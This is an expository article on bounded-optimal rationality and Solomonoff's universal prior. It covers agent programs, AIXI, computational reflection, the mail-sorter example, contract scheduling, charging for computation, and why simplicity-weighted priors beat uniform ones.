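# Bounded-Optimal Rationality, Self-Reference and Solomonoff's Universal Prior

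## Background: agents, programs and Solomonoff's universal prior

Bounded-optimal rationality is a standard of good decision-making for agents with limited time and memory. It applies to whole programs rather than single decisions. An agent meets the standard if no other program its machine could run would do better, on average, across a given range of situations. Applying the standard requires specifying that range and how much each situation counts. One option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the theory of induction in the 1960s, is to include every situation that a computer program could generate and give shorter programs more weight. Self-reference arises because an agent that is short of computing time has reason to compute things about itself, such as which calculation to run next, what it will do later, and whether to change its own code.

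### Agents, environments and perfect rationality

An agent here is anything that takes in observations and produces actions, regardless of what is inside it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use a simple set-up in which time moves in steps and the environment starts in a fixed state. At each step, a filter turns the current state into an observation, which may reveal only part of that state. The agent produces an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the action. In a chess game, the state includes the position and the time left on both clocks, and an observation might be the opponent's latest move.

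An agent function is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. One can picture it as an endless table that lists an action beside each history. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the table also covers the moments when an agent is still working out what to do. The definition doesn't require the table to be easy, or even possible, to produce.

Put an agent function $f$ into an environment $E$ and the whole sequence of states follows. A utility function $U$ gives that sequence a number. The designer supplies $U$, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, but has a probability $p(E)$ for each one in a set $\mathbf{E}$, the agent function's expected utility is the weighted average

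$$V(f,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\text{effects}(f,E)),$$

where $\text{effects}(f,E)$ is the sequence of states that results. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest expected utility:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f,\mathbf{E}).$$

A perfectly rational agent need not be omniscient. It maximizes an average over $p$, so it can take a good bet and lose. The definition is unrealistic because the maximum ranges over all agent functions, including those that no machine could produce in time.

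### The function and the program

An agent program is code that runs on a particular machine. In each time step the machine executes a finite number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action, which is often the null action because the program has not finished. Running the program therefore produces an agent function that includes these delays, but for most agent functions the machine has no program that produces them. Russell and Subramanian call the functions that a given machine can produce "feasible". Feasibility requires the right output at the right moment, whereas computability only requires that some program eventually gives the right output.

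Russell and Subramanian's example is chess under tournament rules, played on an ordinary personal computer against a population of grandmasters. The perfectly rational agent function maximises expected points. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would pick the best move if it could finish, but they remark that it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Its agent function therefore gives the null action at every step until its time runs out and it loses the game. The search continues even then, because nothing in the code responds to the clock. On a machine fast enough to finish the search, the same code would have a quite different agent function. Their remedy, bounded optimality, is to look for the program with the highest expected points among those the machine can run.

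### Program length as a measure of complexity

The definition of perfect rationality does not specify $p(E)$. Solomonoff's way of specifying it starts from a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape, and a universal one can imitate any other if its input includes a description of that machine. We fix one universal machine and call it $U$, although the same letter customarily denotes utility too. The programs for this machine are strings of bits.

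The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it as

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\},$$

with $\ell(p)$ for the length of $p$ in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A million coin flips will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since there is no pattern for a program to exploit and it has to contain the flips themselves. Other objects, such as an environment or a probability distribution, get a complexity by way of some standard encoding as a string. A different universal machine gives different values of $K$, but only up to a constant, namely the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No program computes $K$ in general. A search can turn up shorter and shorter programs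 for $x$, but it cannot rule out that some still shorter one, which has been running for a year, is about to print $x$ too.

The programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. For example, the set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, but adding 01 would break the condition because 01 begins with the program 0. Suppose that fair coin flips supply the machine's input. The probability that the flips begin with a particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Because the programs are prefix-free, the flips can begin with at most one of them, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

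### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior, $M$, gives a string $x$ the probability that $U$ produces output beginning with $x$ when its input is coin flips:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The star stands for any continuation, or none. Here $U$ is a machine that prints its output one symbol at a time, never erases a symbol and may run forever. The sum includes only minimal programs, so if a program produces $x$, it excludes every longer program that begins with the same bits.

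Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program contributes $2^{-10}$, about 0.001, and a 20-bit program contributes $2^{-20}$, a little under one millionth.

The probability that the next bit is 1, after the string $x$, is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 20, and that they disagree about the next bit. The 10-bit program has 1024 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Learning under the universal prior consists only of eliminating programs whose predictions fail. If the 10-bit program gets the next bit wrong, it drops out of the sum for good and the 20-bit program has all the remaining weight.

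$M$ has a second description, as a weighted sum over hypotheses in a class wide enough to contain every computable probability distribution. A hypothesis $\mu$ has a weight $w_\mu$, for which the usual choice is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so dropping every term but one can only make it smaller. What remains is the property known as dominance:

$$M(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string } x.$$

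The weight depends on the hypothesis but not on the string. If $\mu$ has a complexity of 20 bits, $M$ assigns every string at least about a millionth of the probability that $\mu$ assigns it, however long the string is.

Strictly, $M$ is a semimeasure, not a probability distribution. The probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than the probability of $x$, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. The missing probability is in effect assigned to the data stopping after $x$. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities at each step so that they add up, which preserves dominance.

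### Two kinds of approximation

No program computes the universal prior exactly, but there are degrees of incomputability, and two of them come up constantly in this subject.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below without ever reporting how close it is. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain why $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable. A procedure can run all programs in parallel, a few steps each in turn, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total only rises and it converges to $M(x)$, but we can never tell how much will be added by programs that have not yet printed $x$.

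A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, though again nothing signals when they have. Here the guesses may go up as well as down. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which has some answer ready whenever the user interrupts it. An ordinary Turing machine can go no further than this without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop.

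The conditional probabilities needed for prediction are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. A conditional probability is $M(xy)$ divided by $M(x)$, and both are approximated from below. When the estimate of $M(x)$ rises, the estimate of the ratio can fall, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

$M$ is not computable outright, and the proof uses an argument that recurs wherever programs predict programs. Suppose $M$ were computable. Then a program could build a sequence by repeatedly computing $M$'s probability that the next bit is 1, writing 0 if that probability is above one half, and writing 1 otherwise. $M$ would give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, and so give the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence would be the output of a program, and hence one of the hypotheses, so by dominance the probability of its first $t$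 bits could never fall below that hypothesis's weight. If the weight were $2^{-30}$, for example, the contradiction would appear at the 31st bit.

Repairing the prior can make it harder to compute. Solomonoff's rescaled version is still limit computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that the more obvious repair, discarding every program that prints only finitely many symbols, yields a prior that is not limit computable for some universal machines.

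### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the prior from passive prediction to action. In his setting the environment returns an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$ in each cycle, and the agent, AIXI, aims at the largest total reward up to a final cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its action in cycle $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

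It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is the universal prior again, with actions added. It runs over all programs $q$ that, given the agent's actions as input, return exactly this sequence of observations and rewards. The sequence includes the past, so a program that contradicts anything the agent has already seen contributes nothing.
- The square bracket is the reward still to come, from the present cycle to the last.
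- The alternating sums and maxima are planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the agent's best action at that point. They alternate in order of time because a later action can depend on what the agent has observed by then.
- The arg max at the front picks out the action that starts the best plan. After the environment's reply the calculation begins afresh.

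AIXI considers every program that fits its history, not just the simplest. Suppose one cycle is left and two programs fit. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Left scores $2^{-10}$, about 0.00098, and right scores $3\times 2^{-12}$, about 0.00073, so AIXI goes left. If the second program gave 5 for right instead, right would score about 0.00122 and AIXI would go right.

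AIXI is a perfectly rational agent whose utility is total reward and whose probabilities come from the universal prior. It is an agent function that no agent program can implement, because the sum over $q$ is incomputable. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable, which would at least have allowed a program to converge on its actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) revised this. When two actions have exactly the same value, successive approximations can alternate between them forever, and no finite computation can establish that they are tied. With an infinite horizon, the original definition of value also conditions on the agent surviving forever, and under that definition AIXI is provably not limit computable. A version of AIXI that chooses an action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable, provided that value is defined recursively,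 one step at a time.

### Computational reflection

The formula for AIXI includes programs for the environment but not for the agent. Hutter models the two as separate machines that exchange symbols, each with a work tape the other cannot access. An agent on a real machine takes time to compute, and the environment changes in the meantime, so the agent's own computation is one of the things worth reasoning about.

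In computational reflection, a program uses a representation of itself to compute about its own computation. Brian Cantwell Smith gave the idea its standard form in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), in which he set out to build a system that could reason "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferences. He wanted a program to be able to inspect and change a full description of its current state at any point in a computation, resume from the changed description, and inspect the procedures that do the inspecting in the same way, to any depth. He built 3-LISP, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, with these abilities. In principle, 3-LISP is an infinite tower in which each level runs the one below it, but Smith showed that a finite machine can implement it.

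In *Computational reflection*, Pattie Maes emphasizes the word "consequentially". She describes a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a causally connected way, and she explains the connection with a robot arm. A control program stores numbers for the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves. In a reflective system, the numbers describe the system itself. They stay accurate as the system changes, and altering them alters what the system does. A program that only stores a copy of its own source code in a file would not qualify.

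Her examples are modest. The medical expert system MYCIN had a rule to the effect that, if it is not known whether anything interferes with the patient's bleeding, the system should conclude that nothing does. The condition of this rule concerns the state of the program's knowledge and not the patient. Maes also notes two limits. No representation contains complete information about its object, and some kernel of the system has to stay out of reach of modification if the system is to keep running. (Smith later reserved "reflection" for something more ambitious, a system's reasoning about itself in relation to the world around it, and used "introspection" for what Maes describes. The older and narrower sense is the one that matters here.)

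The study of bounded agents covers three forms of reflection, and a chess program could have all of them. It might choose its own computations, which is called metareasoning, by working out whether one more line of play is worth the time. It might predict itself, by estimating which move it would make in a position ten moves ahead, when it will have less time to think. Or it might rewrite itself, by replacing its search routine with one that it expects to win more games.

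## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

The idea of judging whole programs came out of a longer discussion about the limits of decision-makers. From the 1950s on, the economist Herbert Simon argued that real people and firms have limited time and powers of deliberation, and he called rational choice under these limits bounded rationality. In his best-known model, satisficing, an agent looks through its options until one meets a preset "aspiration level" and then stops. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many actual decision-makers, but they don't find it a general method for designing a limited agent. Simon could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

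The statistician I. J. Good included the cost of thinking when calculating the best decision. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, quote his 1952 remark that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". In 1971 Good distinguished type I rationality, maximising expected utility, from type II, which also accounts for the cost of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian read type II rationality as a standard for single decisions. In chess, for example, the agent should examine whichever positions lead to the best move it could find before its time runs out. But choosing those positions also takes time, and the definition doesn't count that time. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987 for getting the most value out of computation, given the problems an agent expects and its resources. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian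 defined it formally as a property of programs.

### From functions to programs

Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs that it can run. Write $\text{Agent}(l,M)$ for the agent function that program $l$ produces on $M$, delays included. In this notation, the feasible agent functions are those that some program produces:

$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f \mid \text{some } l\in\mathcal{L}_M \text{ has } \text{Agent}(l,M)=f\}.$$

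A perfectly rational agent maximises $V(f,\mathbf{E})$ over all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),\qquad V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=V(\text{Agent}(l,M),\mathbf{E}).$$

The utility function, the environments and their probabilities are the same in both definitions. Only the set of candidates differs.

Some program therefore always meets the standard. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or $2^{26}$ bits, which can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because this set is finite, at least one program scores at least as well as every other under tournament conditions.

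The definition also needs no separate penalty for thinking. A program that thinks for too long loses games on time, and those losses already lower $V$. But the definition doesn't guarantee that any single decision is good. A bounded-optimal chess program may play a bad move that ten more seconds of search would have corrected, as long as no other program does better over all the games.

The agent doesn't have to find $l_{\text{opt}}$ itself, either. The designer searches for it, and the definition doesn't count that work. Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much smaller problem than chess, and they don't claim to know the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

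### The mail sorter

The example is a machine that reads the zipcode on an envelope and sends the letter to a bin. Each letter is a separate episode, and the machine jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. The real sorter on which the example is based used a single neural network on a chip.

Russell and Subramanian's model has a set of decision rules, which one can think of as networks of different sizes. Each rule is a black box with a run time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, the expected utility of the action it recommends. If the right bin has utility 1 and the wrong bin 0, quality is the probability of reading the zipcode correctly. Another rule takes no time and recommends the reject bin. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order on the same letter, and when the deadline comes or the sequence ends, it takes the action recommended by the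 highest-quality rule that has finished. A signal announces the next letter, so the machine can always act in time to prevent a jam.

The best program depends on the kind of deadline.

- With a deadline at a known time, it is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time.
- With no deadline but a cost of $c$ per second, it is again a single rule, the one with the largest $q_i - c\,t_i$.
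- With a random deadline, a sequence can beat every single rule, because a quick rule gives the machine something to act on while a better one is still running.

Suppose the rules in a sequence run in order of increasing quality and the $i$-th finishes at time $T_i$. Let $P(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has come by time $t$. The value of the sequence is

$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(T_{i+1})-P(T_i)\big]\,q_i,$$

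where $P(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each term is the probability that the deadline falls while rule $i$ is the best one finished, times the quality of rule $i$.

Russell and Subramanian's example includes three rules. Rule $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. In the program $r_1r_2$, the rules finish at 2 and 7 seconds. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after the second with probability 0.3, so the program scores $0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$. The highest-quality rule, $r_3$, scores only $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ on its own because it usually finishes too late.

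In this example $r_2$ alone also scores 0.25, since the benefit of an early answer from $r_1$ cancels the harm of delaying $r_2$ by two seconds. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3, the sequence $r_1r_2$ would score 0.30 and be the single best option.

To find the best sequence from a large stock of rules, Russell and Subramanian first cut down the candidates. There is no point in running a worse rule after a better one, because the machine would ignore its answer, and no point in running a slow rule before a quicker one that is at least as good. That fixes the order, but it leaves open which rules to include, and with 40 rules there are still about a trillion combinations. So they fill in a table instead. The entry $S(i,t)$ is the best score of any sequence that ends with rule $i$ at time $t$:

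$$S(i,t)=\max_{k<i}\big[S(k,t-t_i)+(q_i-q_k)(1-P(t))\big].$$

Adding rule $i$ after rule $k$ improves the answer by $q_i-q_k$, but only if rule $i$ finishes before the deadline. In the example, $r_1$ alone scores $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. Adding $r_2$ contributes $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, which brings the total to 0.25 as before. The number of steps grows as $n^2L$ for $n$ rules with a total run time of $L$. For exponentially distributed deadlines, a similar table takes only about $n^2$ steps. The designer does this computation once, before the machine sorts any letters.

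Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter with 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network with a run time of $t$ seconds reads a zipcode correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$. The optimal sequence and the best single network both did best overall at about six letters a minute, where the sequence had an advantage of about 7 per cent without any extra hardware. Simple rules for choosing a single network were less dependable. Choosing the network that finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters worked badly when letters came every 3 seconds or faster, and choosing the one that finishes in time for half of them fell far behind once the average gap was more than 5 seconds. In another run, with an average gap of 20 seconds and a varying spread, the sequence's lead grew as arrivals became less regular, while its own performance hardly changed.

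The 7 per cent depends on the assumed accuracy curve, and nobody measured it on a working sorter. The optimality proof covers only sequences of independent rules. A program that passed a small network's partial results to a larger one might do better on the same chip, but Russell and Subramanian leave that case for later work.

### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is very sensitive to detail. A program can fail the test because one instruction takes slightly longer than it needs to. Computer scientists had the same problem with ordinary algorithms and solved it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality.

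Let $kM$ be a version of $M$ that runs $k$ times as fast. On average over the environments, a program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if

$$\text{there is a } k \text{ such that, for every program } l',\quad V(l,kM,\mathbf{E})\ge V(l',M,\mathbf{E}).$$

The same $k$ has to work against every competitor, and the competitors stay on the original machine. A worst-case version uses some measure $n$ of an environment's complexity, such as the number of cities in a route-planning problem, and compares each program's lowest score among environments of complexity $n$. The program on the faster machine has to match its competitors for every $n$ beyond some threshold. An algorithm that is optimal in the usual sense, meaning fastest up to a constant factor, is a special case.

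In the three-rule example, $r_3$ fails the strict test because its score of 0.21 is less than 0.25. But on a machine 1.1 times as fast, it finishes after about 6.4 seconds and scores just over 0.25, so it passes the asymptotic test. Rule $r_1$ fails both tests because its quality is 0.2, and no increase in speed can raise its score above that.

The speed-up applies to the machine because extra time would not make sense here. These programs control how long they run, and the next letter arrives whether or not they have finished.

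The definition does not limit the size of $k$. Even the exhaustive chess search described earlier could in principle qualify, with a $k$ of about $10^{50}$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program of this kind "unless $k$ were enormous", so a claim of asymptotic bounded optimality is not very informative until someone works out $k$.

### Programs for unknown deadlines

In one important case the constant is known and small. Suppose the designer doesn't know when the deadline will fall, or even how likely each time is. Russell and Subramanian use a construction by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein (1991) to build what they call a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every pattern of deadlines. The machine runs a good program for a deadline of 1 second, then one for 2 seconds, then one for 4, and so on. When the deadline comes, it acts on the best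 answer so far.

The universal program loses time to earlier runs and to the run that is interrupted. Suppose an interruption comes at 31 seconds, just before the 16-second run would have ended. The longest finished run is then the 8-second one, a little over a quarter of the elapsed time. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run approaches 4 for later interruptions of this kind, but never exceeds it. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has therefore always finished a run as good as any that the original machine could have completed with the deadline known in advance. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, their constants multiply the 4.

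For the three rules above, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs $r_1$ for 2 seconds, runs $r_1$ again for 4 seconds because no better rule fits, and then runs $r_3$ for 8 seconds. The table gives its score for the same 10-second spread of deadlines, next to the scores of the other programs.

| Program | Score on $M$ | Score on a machine 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
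| $r_1$ | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| $r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| $r_3$ | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| $r_1r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |

On the faster machine, the universal program easily beats 0.25, the best possible score on $M$, as the theorem guarantees. It also comes close to the best program for the faster machine, $r_3$, which scores 0.58. On $M$ itself, the universal program scores only 0.16, because $r_3$ would not finish until the 11th second. So a designer who knows the distribution of deadlines should use that knowledge, and one who doesn't can compensate with faster hardware.

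A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If the value of an answer instead falls steadily with time, the best moment to stop depends on the rate of decline, which the program is not given. Russell and Subramanian supply this information as an aspiration level, much as in Simon's satisficing. The program stops once its answer is as good as the one the best program for that rate would give.

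If each run is $b$ times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$. This is smallest at $b=2$, where it equals 4, and rises to 4.5 at $b=1.5$ and $b=3$. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that no schedule has a lower worst-case ratio than doubling, even if its runs don't grow at a steady rate.

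Partial knowledge of the deadline can improve the ratio. If someone predicts the interruption time, the designer can shift the doubling schedule so that a run ends at that time. That run takes up half the elapsed time, so the ratio is 2 if the prediction is correct, and it is still no worse than 4 if the prediction is wrong. But an interruption just before the predicted time wastes the run that was about to end, and the ratio rises to almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a probability distribution instead of a single predicted time. They guarantee a ratio of $4\ln 2$, about 2.77, between the expected interruption time and the expected length of the longest finished run, while keeping the worst-case limit of 4. They also prove that no schedule with that limit can guarantee a lower ratio of expected values for every distribution.

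### Charging for computation

One can let an agent run any program and reduce its utility according to the computation it uses, rather than limit the programs it can run. Game theorists have tried both approaches. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the limit to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 modelled players as automata with a restricted number of internal states, and the reduction to Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1986 lowered a player's utility for each state its automaton used. Halpern and Pass extended Rubinstein's approach to Turing machines.

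In their framework the agent chooses a machine $N$, which corresponds to a program in Russell and Subramanian's terms. Its expected utility is

$$\sum_{s,t}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,\mathcal{O}(N,s,t),\,\mathcal{C}(N,s,t)\big),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $t$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the output and $\mathcal{C}$ is the complexity of the computation. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. In the simplest case, $u$ is the payoff minus $\mathcal{C}$.

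For example, an agent might have to say whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A right answer earns 10 and "pass" earns 1, but a computation of more than $2^{20}$ steps subtracts 10. If every number is equally likely, a program that always answers "not prime" earns nearly 10, because primes are rare. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent may know of no program that earns much more than 1. Halpern and Pass calculate that learning of a fast, reliable test would then be worth about 9. They value a faster computer in the same way, by comparing the best expected utility before and after the upgrade. Since the agent cannot compute everything, $s$ also covers its mistaken beliefs about mathematics, including states in which a non-prime number is prime.

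The two approaches overlap. The limit of $2^{20}$ steps in the example acts as a penalty that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty per state can lead agents to choose an automaton of any given size. Conversely, Russell and Subramanian's sorter with a fixed time cost already subtracts $c\,t_i$ from quality. More importantly, the approaches differ in where the penalty comes from. In the sorter with random deadlines, slowness is bad because another letter arrives, so the arrival times determine the loss, whereas in Halpern and Pass's framework the modeller chooses the penalty for computation.

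Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, concede that one can make any computable strategy the best one by penalizing all the others heavily enough. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior, because switching takes effort. This seems right, but the explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the size of the penalty.

Penalizing computation can help explain behavior when the penalty is a natural one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, standard theory has them defect throughout, because defecting is best in the last round, hence also in the one before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, however, people often cooperate. Neyman showed that cooperation can be stable between automata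 with limited numbers of states, but Halpern and Pass object that the strategies involved are complicated and need large automata. They instead penalize players for using memory. Copying the opponent's previous move doesn't require counting the rounds, but planning to defect at the end does. If later payoffs are worth less than earlier ones, then in a long enough game the gain from a late defection is smaller than the penalty for the memory needed to count.

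A charge can also leave a game with no stable outcome. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the charge for a random strategy is slightly higher than for a fixed one. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and carries a lower charge, so neither player randomises. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would do better to switch. Halpern and Pass regard this as a strength of their framework, since even championship players don't randomise evenly. Like Russell and Subramanian, they don't charge for finding the best program. They assume the players already know it from experience or analysis.

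Psychologists use bounded optimality to model human thought. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, specify a machine with human limits, an environment and a utility function, work out the best program for that machine, and compare its behaviour with what people do. They use this optimisation as a tool for analysis and don't claim that people carry it out in their heads. They also distinguish the environment a person has adapted to from the one in the laboratory, so behaviour that looks like a mistake in an experiment may be optimal for ordinary life. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to a wide range of cognitive biases. They emphasise that a bounded-optimal standard is attainable by definition, unlike classical rationality. They treat a person's limits as fixed during the analysis and redo it if the limits change substantially.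 The worry about adjustable costs applies here too, because a theorist who can choose both the limits and the environment after seeing the data can make many kinds of behaviour appear optimal.

### Dependence on the machine and the environments

The main objection to bounded optimality is that whether a program qualifies depends on the machine and the set of environments, both of which the designer has to specify. The same program can be bounded-optimal on one computer but not on another.

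The dependence on the machine is deliberate, because a standard that ignored the machine would be either impossible for a small computer to meet or too easy for a large one. Ideally, though, a good design would remain good after a hardware upgrade. Russell and Subramanian suggest that asymptotically optimal designs should be stable over fairly wide ranges of speed and memory, provided that the machine is neither so small that every change matters nor so powerful that it can compute the perfectly rational action. They offer this as speculation, and the three-rule example shows how it can fail. The rule $r_2$ is optimal on the original machine, but it cannot score more than 0.5 at any speed. On the machine that is four times as fast, $r_3$ scores 0.58, so $r_2$ is not even asymptotically optimal for that machine.

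The choice of environments matters more. If the set contains a single environment, the best program may have the right actions written into it. Halpern and Pass's example with prime numbers has the same problem. If the agent chooses its program after the input is settled, the best choice is one that prints the correct answer without doing any arithmetic. A program's score reflects something like good reasoning only if the program has to handle a variety of situations. Even then, someone who can choose the probabilities freely can favour almost any program by giving most of the weight to the environments in which it does well.

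Perfect rationality has the same problem, because its definition contains the same set $\mathbf{E}$ and the same probabilities $p(E)$. Lewis and colleagues note more generally that any claim of optimality is relative to some environment. This shared dependence is a fair reply to someone who prefers the classical standard, but it doesn't tell a designer which probabilities to use. The operator of a mail sorter can estimate them by recording how often letters arrive and how often each network misreads them. The designer of a general-purpose agent has no such record for the situations the agent will meet, and needs another way to decide which environments to include and how to weight them.

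## Why the universal prior is used as the reference environment

If we avoid favouring any environment by giving them all the same weight, all programs tie and "the best program" has no useful meaning.

### Why equal weights fail

Some environments last for $m$ steps and can be written as a table that gives a reward of 0 or 1 for every sequence of actions the agent might have taken so far. If all such tables have equal weight, then half of those that fit the agent's history give 1 for its next action and half give 0, whichever action it picks. Every program therefore receives a total reward of $m/2$ on average, including one that never does anything, so every program is bounded-optimal.

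Computer scientists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, for search and optimisation, in 1997. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves one for a learner that sees the labels of some objects and has to guess the rest. If every way of labelling the objects is equally likely, any learner gets on average half of its guesses wrong when there are two labels, and nine tenths wrong when there are ten. In the paper's example, a thousand years of blue skies would, under the same assumption, leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

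Giving every environment equal weight amounts to assuming, with near certainty, that there is nothing to learn, even though it looks impartial. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that among strings of a given length, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ have a description that is $k$ or more bits shorter than the string itself. For a saving of 20 bits, that is at most about one string in 500,000. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems absurd for any real situation. Also, if the list of environments is infinite, equal positive weights add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

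### Equal treatment for programs

None of this establishes which environments to favour. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) offers an argument for Solomonoff's choice that keeps some of the appeal of equal treatment. The argument assumes only that some program generates the environment, and it treats all programs alike instead of all environments. Each bit of the program is then a coin flip, as in the background section's definition of the universal prior. Environments get unequal weights because coin flips produce a given short program more often than a given long one. The resulting prior favours environments with some structure, without specifying what kind.

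The universal prior also agrees with how people extend patterns. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but the expected answer is 10. The test partly measures whether people use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. The universal prior applies this principle numerically by giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

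Legg and Hutter consider only computable environments. Nobody could use an incomputable one to test an agent on a computer, and without the restriction most environments would be infinitely complex and offer little to learn. A computable environment can still behave randomly, because a program can easily compute the probabilities of a fair coin's flips even though it can't predict the flips themselves.

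### What ignorance of the source costs

The strongest argument for the prior is a guarantee about prediction that follows easily from dominance. Here $M$ again denotes the universal prior, not the agent's machine. The log loss of a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor assigned to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits, and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits.

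The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their log losses add up to $-\log_2 M(x)$. A predictor that knew the true source $\mu$ from the start would lose $-\log_2\mu(x)$. The difference between them is the price of not knowing the source, and since $M(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$,

$$-\log_2 M(x)+\log_2\mu(x)=\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}=K(\mu),$$

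where the last step uses the usual weight $w_\mu=2^{-K(\mu)}$. (If we define $M$ by coin flips instead, the bound can shift by a constant.) A source with a complexity of 100 bits therefore costs about 100 bits in all, however long the sequence gets. Over a million predictions, that averages 0.0001 bits each.

If the source is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever $M$ gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so for a source with a 100-bit program this can happen at most about 100 times. A predictor that weights all sequences equally loses 1 bit on every prediction, however much data it has seen, so it loses a million bits over a million predictions.

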